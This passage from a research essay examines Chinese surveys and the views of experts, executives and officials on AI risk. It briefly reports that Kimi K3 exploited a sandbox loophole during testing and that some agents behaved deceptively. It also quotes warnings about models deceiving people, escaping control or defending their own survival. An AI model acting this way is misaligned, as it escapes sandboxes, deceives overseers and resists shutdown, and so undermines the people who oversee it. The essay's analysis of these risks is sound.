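None of these surveys measures concern about jobs, privacy, fraud and misinformation on one scale, so any ranking of application risks is rough. In the Melbourne survey, the harm Chinese respondents most often reported experiencing was inaccurate output, at 62%, but they may fear a rarer harm much more.

Many people in China worry about AI-generated misinformation. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 70% of Chinese respondents were unsure whether they could trust online content because AI might have produced it, and 86% wanted laws and action against AI-generated misinformation. The survey also found that 58% were concerned that bots or AI content would manipulate elections. This last figure is hard to interpret because Chinese voters do not choose the national leadership, and some respondents may have been thinking of foreign elections.

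The best evidence of how views on fraud and jobs have changed over time comes from Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Cognition and Empowerment*. They compared two surveys of urban internet users that another part of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences ran, with 4,000 people in July 2019 and 5,000 in July 2023. In 2023, 49.4% were following news about criminals using AI for telephone and online fraud, more than followed any other recent AI story. Two months earlier, police had publicised the case of a company head in Fuzhou who lost 4.3 million yuan (about $600,000) in ten minutes. People seem to have paid most attention to the danger they could imagine happening to them, though they may have followed the story without being afraid.

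In 2023, average agreement with the statement "I worry AI may replace my job" was about 45 out of 100, below the midpoint. Young people and those without a degree worried more. In 2026, Chinese respondents in the nine-country survey leaned towards agreeing with a broader statement, that AI is likely to cause widespread unemployment, averaging 4.67 out of 7. Worry about jobs may well have grown between the two surveys, because AI improved enormously in that time. People may also find it easier to imagine others losing their jobs than losing their own.

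Yang and Zhang also report that anxiety about failing to keep up with technology rose between 2019 and 2023, especially among people over 35 and those without a degree. Agreement with "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points out of 100, while optimism about AI fell. Worry grew over those four years as AI became more familiar. By 2023, more people had used AI, and over 80% had encountered facial recognition. The 2023 survey took place before free, capable Chinese chatbots were common, and the mood may have improved since.

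Privacy is the hardest of these worries to measure. *Beyond Risk Reduction* includes it among the eight statements about risk but gives only one average for all eight, so we can't tell whether people worry more about privacy than about jobs. The paper does give separate figures for how acceptable people find particular uses of AI. Household robots scored highest, at 5.66 out of 7, while virtual companions scored 3.96 and virtual presenters or livestream hosts 4.00. People seem more comfortable with machines that do chores than with machines that replace a friend or a presenter. Deepfakes are a related concern. Vivian Wang's article describes a Chinese feminist group that found tutorials for making sexually explicit deepfakes openly available on social media, and whose attempts to report the images failed.

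### Very few questions about future risks

Very few polls cover the Chinese public's views on AGI or loss of control. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, May 2024), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI, reviewed the polls and found none with a fully representative sample. It judged those on frontier risks "not at all representative". With that caveat, it reported that the public seemed to believe both that advanced AI could cause human extinction and that people could control the risk.

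The only relevant new poll found from the previous six months came from *The Paper*, a state-backed news outlet, in March 2024. Of its respondents, 63% agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35. The pollsters did not make clear what they meant by loss of control, so the 63% could include people with very different fears.

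The nine-country survey is better, although its main subject is military AI. Ipsos questioned 1,000 people in each country online between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table gives the averages for China, Taiwan and the United States.

| Statement (shortened) | China | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines should never decide life and death without human control | 5.49 | 5.71 | 6.05 |
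| Unchecked AI development could threaten humanity's existence | 4.89 | 5.33 | 5.59 |
| AI is likely to cause widespread job losses and unemployment | 4.67 | 5.29 | 5.23 |
| AI will let parties manipulate voters more successfully | 4.55 | 4.81 | 5.16 |
| As AI takes over decisions, we risk losing control over our lives | 4.20 | 5.11 | 5.27 |

Chinese respondents were less worried than Americans on every item, but both groups agreed more with the statement about humanity's existence than with the one about jobs. China was not an outlier on existential threats, since Italians averaged 4.85 and Germans 5.03. The headline of Vivian Wang's article is a question about where China's "A.I. Doomers" are. China has no visible movement campaigning against AI as a threat to humanity, but Chinese internet users don't seem to find the idea of such a threat absurd.

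An average of 4.89 doesn't show that many people are seriously worried about it, though. The word "unchecked" makes the statement easy to agree with, because most technologies sound dangerous if nobody checks them. The researchers did not ask how likely the threat was, when it might arrive, or what people would give up to prevent it, and none of the statements mentions AGI.

China had the lowest average of the nine countries on the statement about losing control over our lives, about half a point below Finland, the next lowest. The statement describes people handing over more and more decisions to AI, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that respondents are unconcerned about losing control of an AI system. Someone might welcome AI decisions in a navigation app or a hospital and still be alarmed by a system that refuses to shut down. A survey of students at Tsinghua and Peking universities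 asked more directly about advanced AI, but those students are an elite group.

Chinese support for human control over life-and-death decisions averaged 5.49, again the lowest of the nine but still clearly positive. Chinese respondents also rated the appropriateness of an AI defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention at 4.98 out of 7, compared with 4.31 among Americans. Quite a few people must have accepted the principle of human control but made an exception for national defence. Even so, the autonomous system was the least popular of the six military uses in China, as it was everywhere else. The other five scored between 5.40 and 5.52 in China.

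### Why are people so optimistic?

Vivian Wang's article gives the simplest explanation for this optimism, which is that people in China get a lot out of AI. Chinese companies have focused on practical uses, and most of their leading models are free. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a Shanghai business school, told Wang that people find AI useful, while dangers such as unemployment still feel remote. If this is right, optimism should be greatest for the uses with the most obvious benefits, and should grow as people use AI more.

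The first prediction fits the evidence well. In the Melbourne survey, 82% of Chinese respondents had experienced or seen benefits from AI, and *Beyond Risk Reduction* found that perceived benefits predicted acceptance better than any other factor it measured. The second prediction fits poorly for 2019 to 2023, when use rose and optimism fell. That might be because facial recognition and smart speakers are less useful than a good chatbot, but this explanation would need to be checked.

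Official and media framing may also shape public opinion. The government presents AI as a remedy for unequal healthcare and an ageing workforce, and its AI+ plan promises "higher-quality, beautiful lives". State media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes, as New Savanna's excerpts describe. If framing drives opinion, we would expect people to worry most about the dangers the authorities publicise. The wide interest in AI fraud after the Fuzhou case fits this, though people have good reason to fear fraud regardless of who tells them about it.

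Taiwan offers a rough test of whether official messaging shapes these views, because it shares a language and much of its culture with mainland China but has a free press. Taiwan's average was closer to China's on four statements about AI's benefits to society (China 5.24, Taiwan 5.00, United States 4.55), but closer to the United States' on four statements about AI's risks (China 4.56, Taiwan 5.12, United States 5.30). High hopes for AI evidently do not depend on Beijing's messages, but the unusually low worry is specific to the mainland, and official framing is a plausible cause. This is only one comparison, however, and Taiwan differs from the mainland in many other ways, including an economy that depends heavily on making chips.

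An experiment could help show how much official framing shapes the Chinese public's views of AI risk. In April 2026, a researcher showed 635 Chinese adults mock social media posts about an AI risk and randomly varied whether the warning came from scientists, governments, companies, traditional media, science influencers or AI itself. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) provides the raw data, including participants' fear of AI and trust in it before and after they saw the posts. If official framing is powerful, warnings attributed to governments should change people's views more than the others do.

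Qian thinks that much of what looks like enthusiasm is fear of being left behind. In the 1990s, China exposed its state enterprises to market competition, and more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. In Tiexi, a district of the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were out of a job. Many also lost their housing, healthcare and social life, which their employers had provided. Meanwhile, the Pearl River Delta in the south boomed. She argues that many Chinese people concluded that nobody can stop a great economic change, and that anyone who doesn't adapt in time will get no help.

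The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this the "last bus" mentality. Qian sees it in the crowds who learned English around 2000, the more than 250,000 people who paid for basic AI courses in 2023, and those who queued in 2026 for engineers to install OpenClaw, an AI agent, despite official security warnings. People who think this way may well agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, because refusing it looks worse. Pollsters can't distinguish that answer from real excitement with their usual questions.

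If Qian is right, people will adopt AI quickly while feeling anxious about it, and this will be most common where the layoffs were worst. Yang and Zhang found that anxiety about keeping up was rising and that over 60% of people were actively learning about AI, which fits the first prediction, as does the weak link between risk and acceptance in *Beyond Risk Reduction*. The figures on jobs fit less well, since Chinese respondents in 2026 expected less unemployment from AI than Taiwanese or American respondents did. Qian could answer that people can fear falling behind without expecting mass unemployment. Pollsters could test the regional prediction by comparing families in the north-east with families in the Pearl River Delta, asking separately whether people enjoy AI and whether they feel able to do without it. Until someone does that, her evidence is mainly history and telling examples.

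The last explanation is self-censorship. Yaqiu Wang argues that China's AI debate is quiet because the authorities control it, not because the public consents. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019 and later warned against a national online identity system. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. People can still complain about scams and lost jobs, but there are no independent unions, digital rights groups or public-interest lawyers to turn those complaints into pressure. This explains well why so much private worry leads to little visible protest.

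It explains the poll answers less well. People hiding their views from pollsters would be expected to avoid sensitive questions or give especially mild answers to them. But only 6.6% of Chinese respondents chose "cannot assess" for all six questions about military AI, compared with 28.5% in France. On the statement about parties that manipulate voters, which sounds as politically risky as any in the survey, the gap between China and Taiwan was much smaller than on jobs. Two-thirds of the Chinese respondents in the Melbourne survey said that AI worried them.

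Censorship probably affects what people know more than what they admit. Someone who never sees a post about a self-driving car crash has less reason to worry about self-driving cars, and can honestly tell a pollster they aren't worried. The most likely exception is state surveillance, where people may hide their concerns. None of these polls included a direct question about it, so they are not evidence that nobody minds it.

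### The people pollsters miss

People sign up to online panels to answer surveys, usually for a small reward. In China these panels tend to overrepresent urban and well-educated people, and they leave out anyone who doesn't use the internet. Ipsos set quotas for age, gender and region in the nine-country survey, but 6.4% of its Chinese respondents had a master's degree or higher, several times the share among Chinese adults. The surveys that Yang and Zhang used covered only internet users in larger cities.

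A shortage of rural respondents cannot by itself explain the gap between China and America. Suppose urban residents are two-thirds of Chinese adults but 90% of a panel in which 69% of people say AI's benefits outweigh its risks. In the most extreme case, no rural respondents agree, so about 77% of urban respondents must. The national figure would then be about 51%, still well above the American 35%. This calculation assumes that the panel's urban respondents are typical of urban residents in general, but people who fill in online surveys for fun or money may be keener on technology than their neighbours.

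*Beyond Risk Reduction* used household interviews that reached villages, and 38% of the people in its main analysis lived in rural areas. Living in a city or a village made no significant difference to people's acceptance of AI, and education made only a small difference. Knowledge of AI mattered far more. People who knew more about AI also tended to rate both its benefits and its risks higher, so a survey panel full of such people might overstate both the country's worry and its optimism.

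Even that study misses many people. Its main analysis covers 6,617 of the 10,294 respondents, because the researchers left out the more than one-third who answered "do not know" to at least one key question. Almost 90% of those who remained had at least a high school education, which is far above the share in the adult population unless the figure includes junior secondary school. Pollsters who don't offer "do not know" as an answer push people without an opinion to choose a side, and many of them probably choose the favourable one, because the case for AI is much easier to find in China than the case against it.

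## What do Chinese students, scientists and company heads think about future AI?

Several of China's best-known AI scientists have publicly warned about models that deceive people, improve themselves without human engineers or cause human extinction. Students surveyed in 2024 at the country's two top universities were much less worried. Company heads have said less. Eric Xu of Huawei, who addressed the subject in 2026, thinks Chinese developers should speed up.

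### One survey, two rankings

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. They recruited them through "Treehole", online forums open only to each university's current students, and paid each respondent a random sum between 3 and 20 yuan. The results are now dated, because few of these students can have seen an AI agent carry out a long task when they responded.

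Eighty percent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5% disagreed. Only 17% thought AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 64% did not. They ranked misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) as the least likely cause of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But they ranked existential risk third among the risks of AI itself, behind surveillance and misinformation, or second if only first choices are counted.

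Both rankings can be true because one compares existential risk from AI with nuclear war and the other compares it with problems such as biased algorithms. A student might think nuclear war has a 2% chance of wiping out humanity and AI a 0.1% chance. She would put AI low on a list of causes of extinction. But a 0.1% chance of everyone dying is still very bad, so she could put it high on a list of things that might go wrong with AI. The wording may also have mattered, because "misaligned AI" is only one way AI could cause extinction, and some students may have taken "existential risk" to include AI that helps start a nuclear war.

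A worried minority could also be much of the reason existential risk ranked second. Surveillance had 27% of first choices. If the 17% of students who thought AI might threaten humanity all put existential risk first, the other five risks in the write-up would average about 11% each. Existential risk could then easily come second even though most students dismissed the danger.

Half of the students expected AI to become more intelligent than humans one day, so at least 32% must have expected this without agreeing that AI could threaten humanity. These students accept that such a system will be built, but disagree with people who fear extinction about what it would do.

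American adults also ranked AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a near-identical question in 2023. The two countries differ more clearly on pausing AI development. Among the students, 35% supported stopping the development of large-scale AI systems worldwide for at least six months, compared with 51% to 61% of American adults in polls a year earlier. Still, about 85% of the students wanted the government to regulate AI, and 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

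Respondents had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, which might have made them careful about politics. They still chose surveillance or loss of privacy as their top concern more often than anything else. Some may have been thinking of companies rather than the government, but the result suggests that fear of the authorities did not badly distort the answers. It is also some evidence of a worry that the polls of the general public did not ask about directly.

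### What AI researchers expected in 2023

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) presents a survey by the Center for Long-term AI, a Beijing organisation founded by Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has warned about human extinction from AI. The paper uses "strong AI" to cover AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence. Corvino and Li describe the respondents as young and middle-aged students and scholars in AI-related fields, and report that 76% thought strong AI was achievable and that most did not expect it before 2050.

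Corvino and Li add that around 90% expected strong AI only "after 2120". If that were right, there would be little reason to mention 2050, so the later date may be a mistake and it is safer to rely on the earlier one. Even by the earlier date, most of these respondents thought strong AI was at least a generation away. AI has improved so much since March 2023 that their answers are a poor guide to what they would say now.

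Some Chinese scientists expect general AI to take a long time because they do not think that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a viable path to it. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, collects their views. Someone who agrees with them can take general AI seriously without worrying much about the next chatbot. That view gives less reason to be relaxed about agents, because a model does not need general intelligence to break out of a test environment.

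In April 2023 the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence also studied reactions to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Its *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) describes an online questionnaire for academia, industry and the public. Corvino and Li report that 27% supported the pause and 6% supported a six-month pause on all research into large models. If these were separate answers, about a third wanted some kind of pause, close to the students' 35% a year later. About 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for large models used in social services. People who volunteer for a questionnaire about an open letter probably care more about the subject than their colleagues.

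### What the scientists warn about

Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, warned in 2025 that large models "will deceive people" when they are intelligent enough, and said existential risks deserve attention, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports. Deception would undermine most safeguards, because developers judge whether a model is safe largely by watching how it behaves.

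Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. In the long term, he said, people have not given superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and finding such reasons could take decades. He has compared how a superintelligence would see people to how people see ants, and asked why it should be kind to us if we are not kind to other forms of life. Zeng therefore sees the problem as partly moral. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) includes a statement in which he says the biggest obstacle to coexistence lies with humans, not AI.

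Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, is more concerned with how fast AI is developed and adopted. In July 2025 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI was already showing an ability to improve itself. Once it controls its own training, he argued, it will develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that companies or countries that rush AI into use may gain a temporary advantage but will probably weaken human oversight. This links present and future risks, because careless use today would leave people less able to control a stronger system later.

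Zheng gave safety only one slide of his talk. But he had briefed the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen leaders, on AI that April, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition: World AI Conference Recap* (2025) notes that he had not spoken publicly about frontier AI safety before. Fourteen months later, the preface to version 3.0 of the Framework used very similar words about self-improvement. Others evidently shared his worry, though the similarity doesn't show that the wording came from him.

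Xue Lan, the State Council adviser, went further in his July 2026 interview. He called AI self-improvement without human engineers "a stage that must be avoided", and said more people in the industry were asking whether it was time to pause. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he described the danger of self-improvement but did not answer. He also said that AI may become an extraordinarily powerful partner, but that humanity must keep ultimate control.

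In Pekingnology's translation, Xue also suggested that Europeans and Americans are more anxious because their societies went through the first industrial revolutions and remember how painful the changes were, whereas those technologies were already mature when they reached China. This may be part of the explanation, though many Chinese families have painful memories of the 1990s layoffs. It also doesn't show whether the worry is justified.

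Yao, Xue and Fu Ying all signed the "Shanghai Consensus" in July 2025, together with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other foreign scientists. Earlier statements from the same series of meetings had mostly described future dangers. The consensus says that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Its signatories asked developers for assurances of safety, and governments for red lines that outsiders can verify. Concordia AI, whose chief executive also signed, interprets the change as a sign of greater urgency.

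### Worrying about now and later

In June 2023 Zeng wrote that near-term risks were more urgent than long-term ones. A few days earlier he had signed the international statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He explained his position in a 2023 newspaper feature in Huanqiu, *AI会灭绝人类？科技界为什么又发警告？* ("Will AI wipe out humanity? Why has the tech world issued another warning?").

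Zeng argued that superintelligence might compete with people for resources, but that researchers can still deal with this risk if they start work now. Present AI worried him more because it only looks intelligent. It processes information without understanding it and has no concept of a human being or of death, so it makes mistakes that no person would make. If such a system did something that threatened human survival and nobody noticed in time, the result could be catastrophic. He added that AI could make people hate each other more, or kill them through autonomous weapons, without reaching human-level intelligence.

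So Zeng's "near-term" risks include extinction. How capable a system is and how much damage it can do are separate questions, though Fu's two levels can suggest that today's systems cause limited harm and only tomorrow's could cause a catastrophe. Zeng's scenario depends on someone putting a poorly understood system in charge of something extremely dangerous. The obvious remedy is to keep such AI away from weapons and other critical systems, which is much easier than controlling a superintelligence.

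By February 2026, Zeng was discussing the possible impact of superintelligence and why safety should be the top priority, in an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator that China Daily published as *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (2026). The interviewer had asked about an open letter on superintelligence, so the change of subject is only weak evidence that Zeng has changed his mind about which risk is more urgent.

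Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, also has both concerns. Even before ChatGPT came out, he called the problems of AI "an immediate worry rather than a long-term concern". In a 2022 speech he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines became about as intelligent as humans, but had already lost control of rudimentary ones. He meant that neural networks are hard to steer, and he pointed to biased algorithms and deepfake fraud. At that time he dismissed the danger that people would use AI to create weapons. Yet he has also said that we will lose control of machines that surpass us. Logogram points out that Zhang has some commercial reason to stress these dangers, because he is chief scientist at RealAI, which sells products for securing AI systems.

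Some ethicists think the two concerns need separate theories. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026), in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a Fudan University report on superintelligence, distinguish "empirical" risks from "ontological" ones. Empirical risks, such as misinformation, hallucinations, misuse and deception, come with both narrow and general AI. Ontological risks come with superintelligence and change the way people exist, which includes more than killing them. They argue that superintelligence would be a break with earlier AI, so regulators cannot simply extend a low-to-high risk scale to cover it. But their main example is an American who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot and took his own life in 2025. Gemini was already on sale, so the case does not fit well with their claim that ontological risks begin with superintelligence.

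### The case for worrying about something else

Two other contributors to the 2023 newspaper feature put present harms first. Chen Jie, chief scientist at a cybersecurity company, thought human extinction was a distant worry and that AI might need one more technical breakthrough before it could cause it. Meanwhile, people were already using large models to commit fraud with cloned faces and voices and to write malicious software. Li Zheng, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank, was more concerned about AI's effects on society. He expected AI to replace low- and mid-level white-collar workers while creating few new jobs, and he thought investors' pursuit of profit was pushing start-ups into reckless projects.

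But Chen's reassurance depended on a limit of 2023 models, which answered one question at a time. He wrote that they would become very dangerous if they could keep thinking by themselves, going over the same material repeatedly and deciding how to continue. Today's reasoning models and agents do something close to that. By his own test, the danger is now closer, although he might say that he had a bigger breakthrough in mind.

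Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, asks why, if AI threatens everyone's survival, governments sign declarations at conferences and then go straight back to competing. She argues that defining AI risk has become part of the competition. In her account, when Americans emphasise existential risk from frontier models, they cast Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europeans talk about ethics, which extends their expertise in regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Companies choose the safety benchmarks that suit their own methods.

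Dong still wants solid technical research and contingency plans, and she does not conclude that the dangers are imaginary or that geopolitics is a greater danger than AI. Her argument is a good reason to check who benefits from a warning, but a self-serving warning can still be true. A simpler explanation for the failure to cooperate is that two governments may both believe a race is dangerous and race anyway, because each fears that the other will not stop.

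She would remedy this by letting countries try different kinds of governance and learn from one another. That would suit lending models, because a country that regulates them badly can copy a neighbour with better rules, but it would not suit loss of control, where one country's failed experiment could harm everyone.

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reject the comparison of AI to nuclear technology in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Overcoming the Nuclear Technology Analogy Trap"). They argue that nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories and has limited uses, while AI depends on open-source work and becomes valuable when people apply it widely, which makes it more like solar power in this respect. Nuclear weapons also need scarce materials and large facilities, which other countries can monitor, whereas algorithms and data spread easily.

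The dangers differ too. Nuclear inspectors know what to look for but not where it is, while neither AI regulators nor anyone else can predict exactly what will go wrong or where. Su and Jia call this "common ignorance" (共同无知).

Su and Jia think the comparison is harmful. It makes AI look like a matter of national security, which encourages secrecy and threatens open-source development. It also suggests that China and the United States are in a new Cold War that one of them must win. It may speed up the race, because the nuclear treaty restricted latecomers and countries will want to get ahead before anyone writes a similar one for AI. They also cite research which found that public fear of AI came from experts' messages rather than real disasters. They want experts to separate short-term from long-term risks, so that talk of superintelligence and doomsday doesn't crowd out more realistic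 present problems.

They are convincing about methods of control, because a regulator cannot count copies of an open model the way an inspector counts fuel rods. But the extinction statement that Zeng signed compares AI with nuclear war only as a priority, and does not propose inspecting it in the same way. The most advanced AI is also less widespread than AI in general. Xue thinks that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to develop models at that level, which would make them easier to monitor than if every country could. Shared ignorance about what will go wrong is not a reason for calm either, because it means that nobody can rule out the worst.

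Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains officials, draws the opposite lesson from nuclear history. In *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*, Weng (2025) asks designers to plan for an AI "Chernobyl" and to treat the worst case as certain, however small its probability. He proposes a physical cut-off that works independently of the AI's software, like a circuit breaker, and a way to freeze similar systems around the world when one becomes dangerous. He also suggests that some people should live entirely apart from AI so that it cannot learn how they think, an idea he takes from the science-fiction series *The Three-Body Problem*.

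The student's paper shows that people in official institutions can discuss extreme scenarios openly, though it doesn't represent the School's position. Weng and Su and Jia disagree less than it seems, because Chernobyl was an accident at a power station, and engineers can learn from it without treating AI as a weapon.

Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, made the bluntest case for development. He was responding to calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down, at a forum in Hong Kong that Tsinghua co-hosted on 2 December 2026. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that "development is paramount" and that China should not hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another". He did want rules that make AI systems trustworthy. Yao or Zeng could reply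 that nobody yet knows how to make a much more capable system trustworthy, so those rules might themselves require a delay.

### What company heads have said

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for coordinated control and a slower pace for frontier AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, discussed these calls on 17 September, when a journalist asked him what Huawei thought.

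Xu answered that American companies had more computing power, so perhaps only they knew how complex their models were, and that the risks might be less apparent in the Chinese market. He said Chinese developers needed to speed up until they reached a level where they could feel the risks, and then they might share the Americans' view. He added that he had always believed in balancing development against risk. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the answers, which Huawei published in October, in *华为徐直军回应"美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发"* (2026).

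Foreign coverage focused on Xu's premise, which Reuters summarized in its headline, *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *'Speed up their pace'* that an Oxford researcher agrees with it. The premise is plausible because more capable models can do more dangerous things.

Xu's conclusion is much weaker. Chinese developers can study what went wrong in American laboratories without reproducing it. If the danger does begin at a certain level of capability, the warnings are about reaching that level quickly, before anyone has good safeguards. Xu may have meant, more reasonably, that Chinese companies can't judge a slowdown fairly until they see the evidence themselves, and that stopping now would preserve the American lead. Huawei also makes AI chips, so it would profit if Chinese developers went faster.

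Some Chinese companies may already have encountered the risks that Xu thinks they cannot yet feel. An American company, Frontier Security, found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its sandbox (a closed test environment) during cybersecurity testing. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) mentions the case and says some Chinese agents have also behaved deceptively. She cites Zilan Qian, who argues that many people in the West underestimate China's progress on self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms.

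Liang Wenfeng, the founder and chief executive of DeepSeek, co-wrote a recent company paper that calls the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy", Thorbecke reports. The word may describe a design assumption rather than give a warning, because security engineers routinely treat a program as untrustworthy when they decide what it may access. A single word in a paper with several authors is very weak evidence of whether Liang fears a loss of control over AGI.

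Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese large-model start-up StepFun, gave a clearer signal. He signed the Shanghai Consensus under his own name, endorsing its claim that advanced AI may deceive people and escape their control. But he is only one founder, and his signature does not commit StepFun to anything.

Companies have not published most of what would reveal their real views. Many have promised to test their models for safety, but in July 2025 Concordia AI found their public descriptions of how they do it "relatively generic". Outsiders could not learn from these descriptions which dangerous behaviours a company looks for, what it has found, or what result would make it delay a release. Nor could they tell whether a company privately worries about loss of control, since one that never thinks about it could publish much the same description.

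### Famous names are not a sample

Yao, Zeng and Zhang Bo talk about AI doom, contrary to Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip company Nvidia, who said in September 2026 that nobody in China does, according to IT之家. But the views of a few famous scientists don't show that Chinese researchers in general expect a catastrophe.

The number of famous people who sign open letters about extinction risk from AI is almost no guide to the share of Chinese AI researchers who agree with them. If China had 20,000 AI researchers and only 2% feared extinction, that would still be 400 people, more than enough to fill a conference and sign several open letters. The letters might look exactly the same if half of all the researchers feared it.

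The people who collect such statements usually look for concern. Wasil and Durgin searched Chinese sources for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and focused on statements that acknowledged extreme risks. In one, Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua, suggested that it might have been best never to discover uranium and radium, and said every technology was like nuclear technology. In another, Fang Binxing, a network security specialist at Guangzhou University, warned that AI systems that defend their own "right to survive" could fight against people. Wasil and Durgin say they did not try to describe the debate about how likely such risks are, and they call the scholars who worry about existential risk an influential minority. Logogram likewise chose three scientists who are among the most vocal on safety. MIRI, the American research institute that quotes Yao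 and Zeng, has long warned about superhuman AI.

Scientists also have reasons to exaggerate or hide their views. Logogram suspects that some of them comment on AI safety mainly to join a global class of farsighted experts, especially if they took up the subject recently and say little of substance. Others may keep quiet because shrewd people in China avoid contradicting the Party in public. Scientists can speak more freely before the leadership has settled on a position, so a warning made then is better evidence of sincere belief than one that repeats official language.

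Scientists' statements about safety can be partly checked against the work of the institutes they lead. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 letter that called for a pause and expects AGI in about 2045. He has since argued that it is better to strengthen protections than to weaken AI, and has called for investing as much in responding to risks as in development. Yet his academy has not produced much safety research, according to Logogram. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety should improve at the same rate as capability, and his laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

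## What do Party and state leaders say they fear?

China's leaders talk about keeping people in control of AI and keeping the Party in control of China. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Two months later Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, named six dangers of AI. He listed threats to the Party's political security first and did not include loss of control over AI. Both men want China to develop AI quickly.

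### Xi's four questions

Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the first time he had attended it, as Concordia AI noted. He told his guests that humanity had to face four "questions of the times" (时代之问). The newsletter Sinocism published the Chinese text beside an English translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026). In slightly simpler words, he asked:

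- When machines begin to think, how will people get along with them?
- When algorithms take part in decisions, how can people ensure safety?
- When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up?
- When the divide keeps widening, how can everyone benefit?

The first question comes closest to future risk, and the second could be about the bank's lending model. The last is about countries that get too little AI, which isn't a danger of the technology itself. Xi's word in the second question is *anquan*, which Sinocism translates as "safety" and the official English version, *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), translates as "security".

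Xi then made four points. In the first, on development, he called for more open-source AI, more innovation and more use of AI in industry. In the second, on risk, he asked countries to take "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. These are two of the Framework's three risk categories, and it also calls secondary risks "derivative". He asked countries to set up laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to prevent abuse, and to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end he returned to risk and asked them to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

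It is hard to know how much weight to give this. Xi was speaking to foreigners, and much of the speech was an offer to developing countries, including 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. A promise to keep AI under human control is easy to make in that setting, and he did not explain what loss of control would look like or which measures needed work. But officials at home have also adopted this language. *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), an opinion article in the *People's Daily* on 1 December, begins with his call to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI safe and controllable. Lower officials will probably repeat the phrase as a result, though repeating it does not require them to test any models.

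Chinese leaders had said parts of this before. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in 2023, warned of unforeseeable risks and called for AI to be made more controllable. In July 2024, Party leaders called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. An expert told China Media Project that no document at that level had mentioned AI safety so directly before, and that leaders no longer saw AI mainly as a problem of managing public opinion. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi stressed self-reliance and practical uses, and wanted AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). The technical committee's Framework had listed loss of control as a risk since 2024, and by July 2026 Xi had included it in a speech.

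### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen published his essay on 13 September 2026 in the CAC's magazine, as Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) reported. The Chinese financial site JRJ carried his account of the risks in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). In his order, they are:

1. Political security. Hostile forces can use deepfakes, AI-written posts and armies of automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict, cheaply and in bulk.
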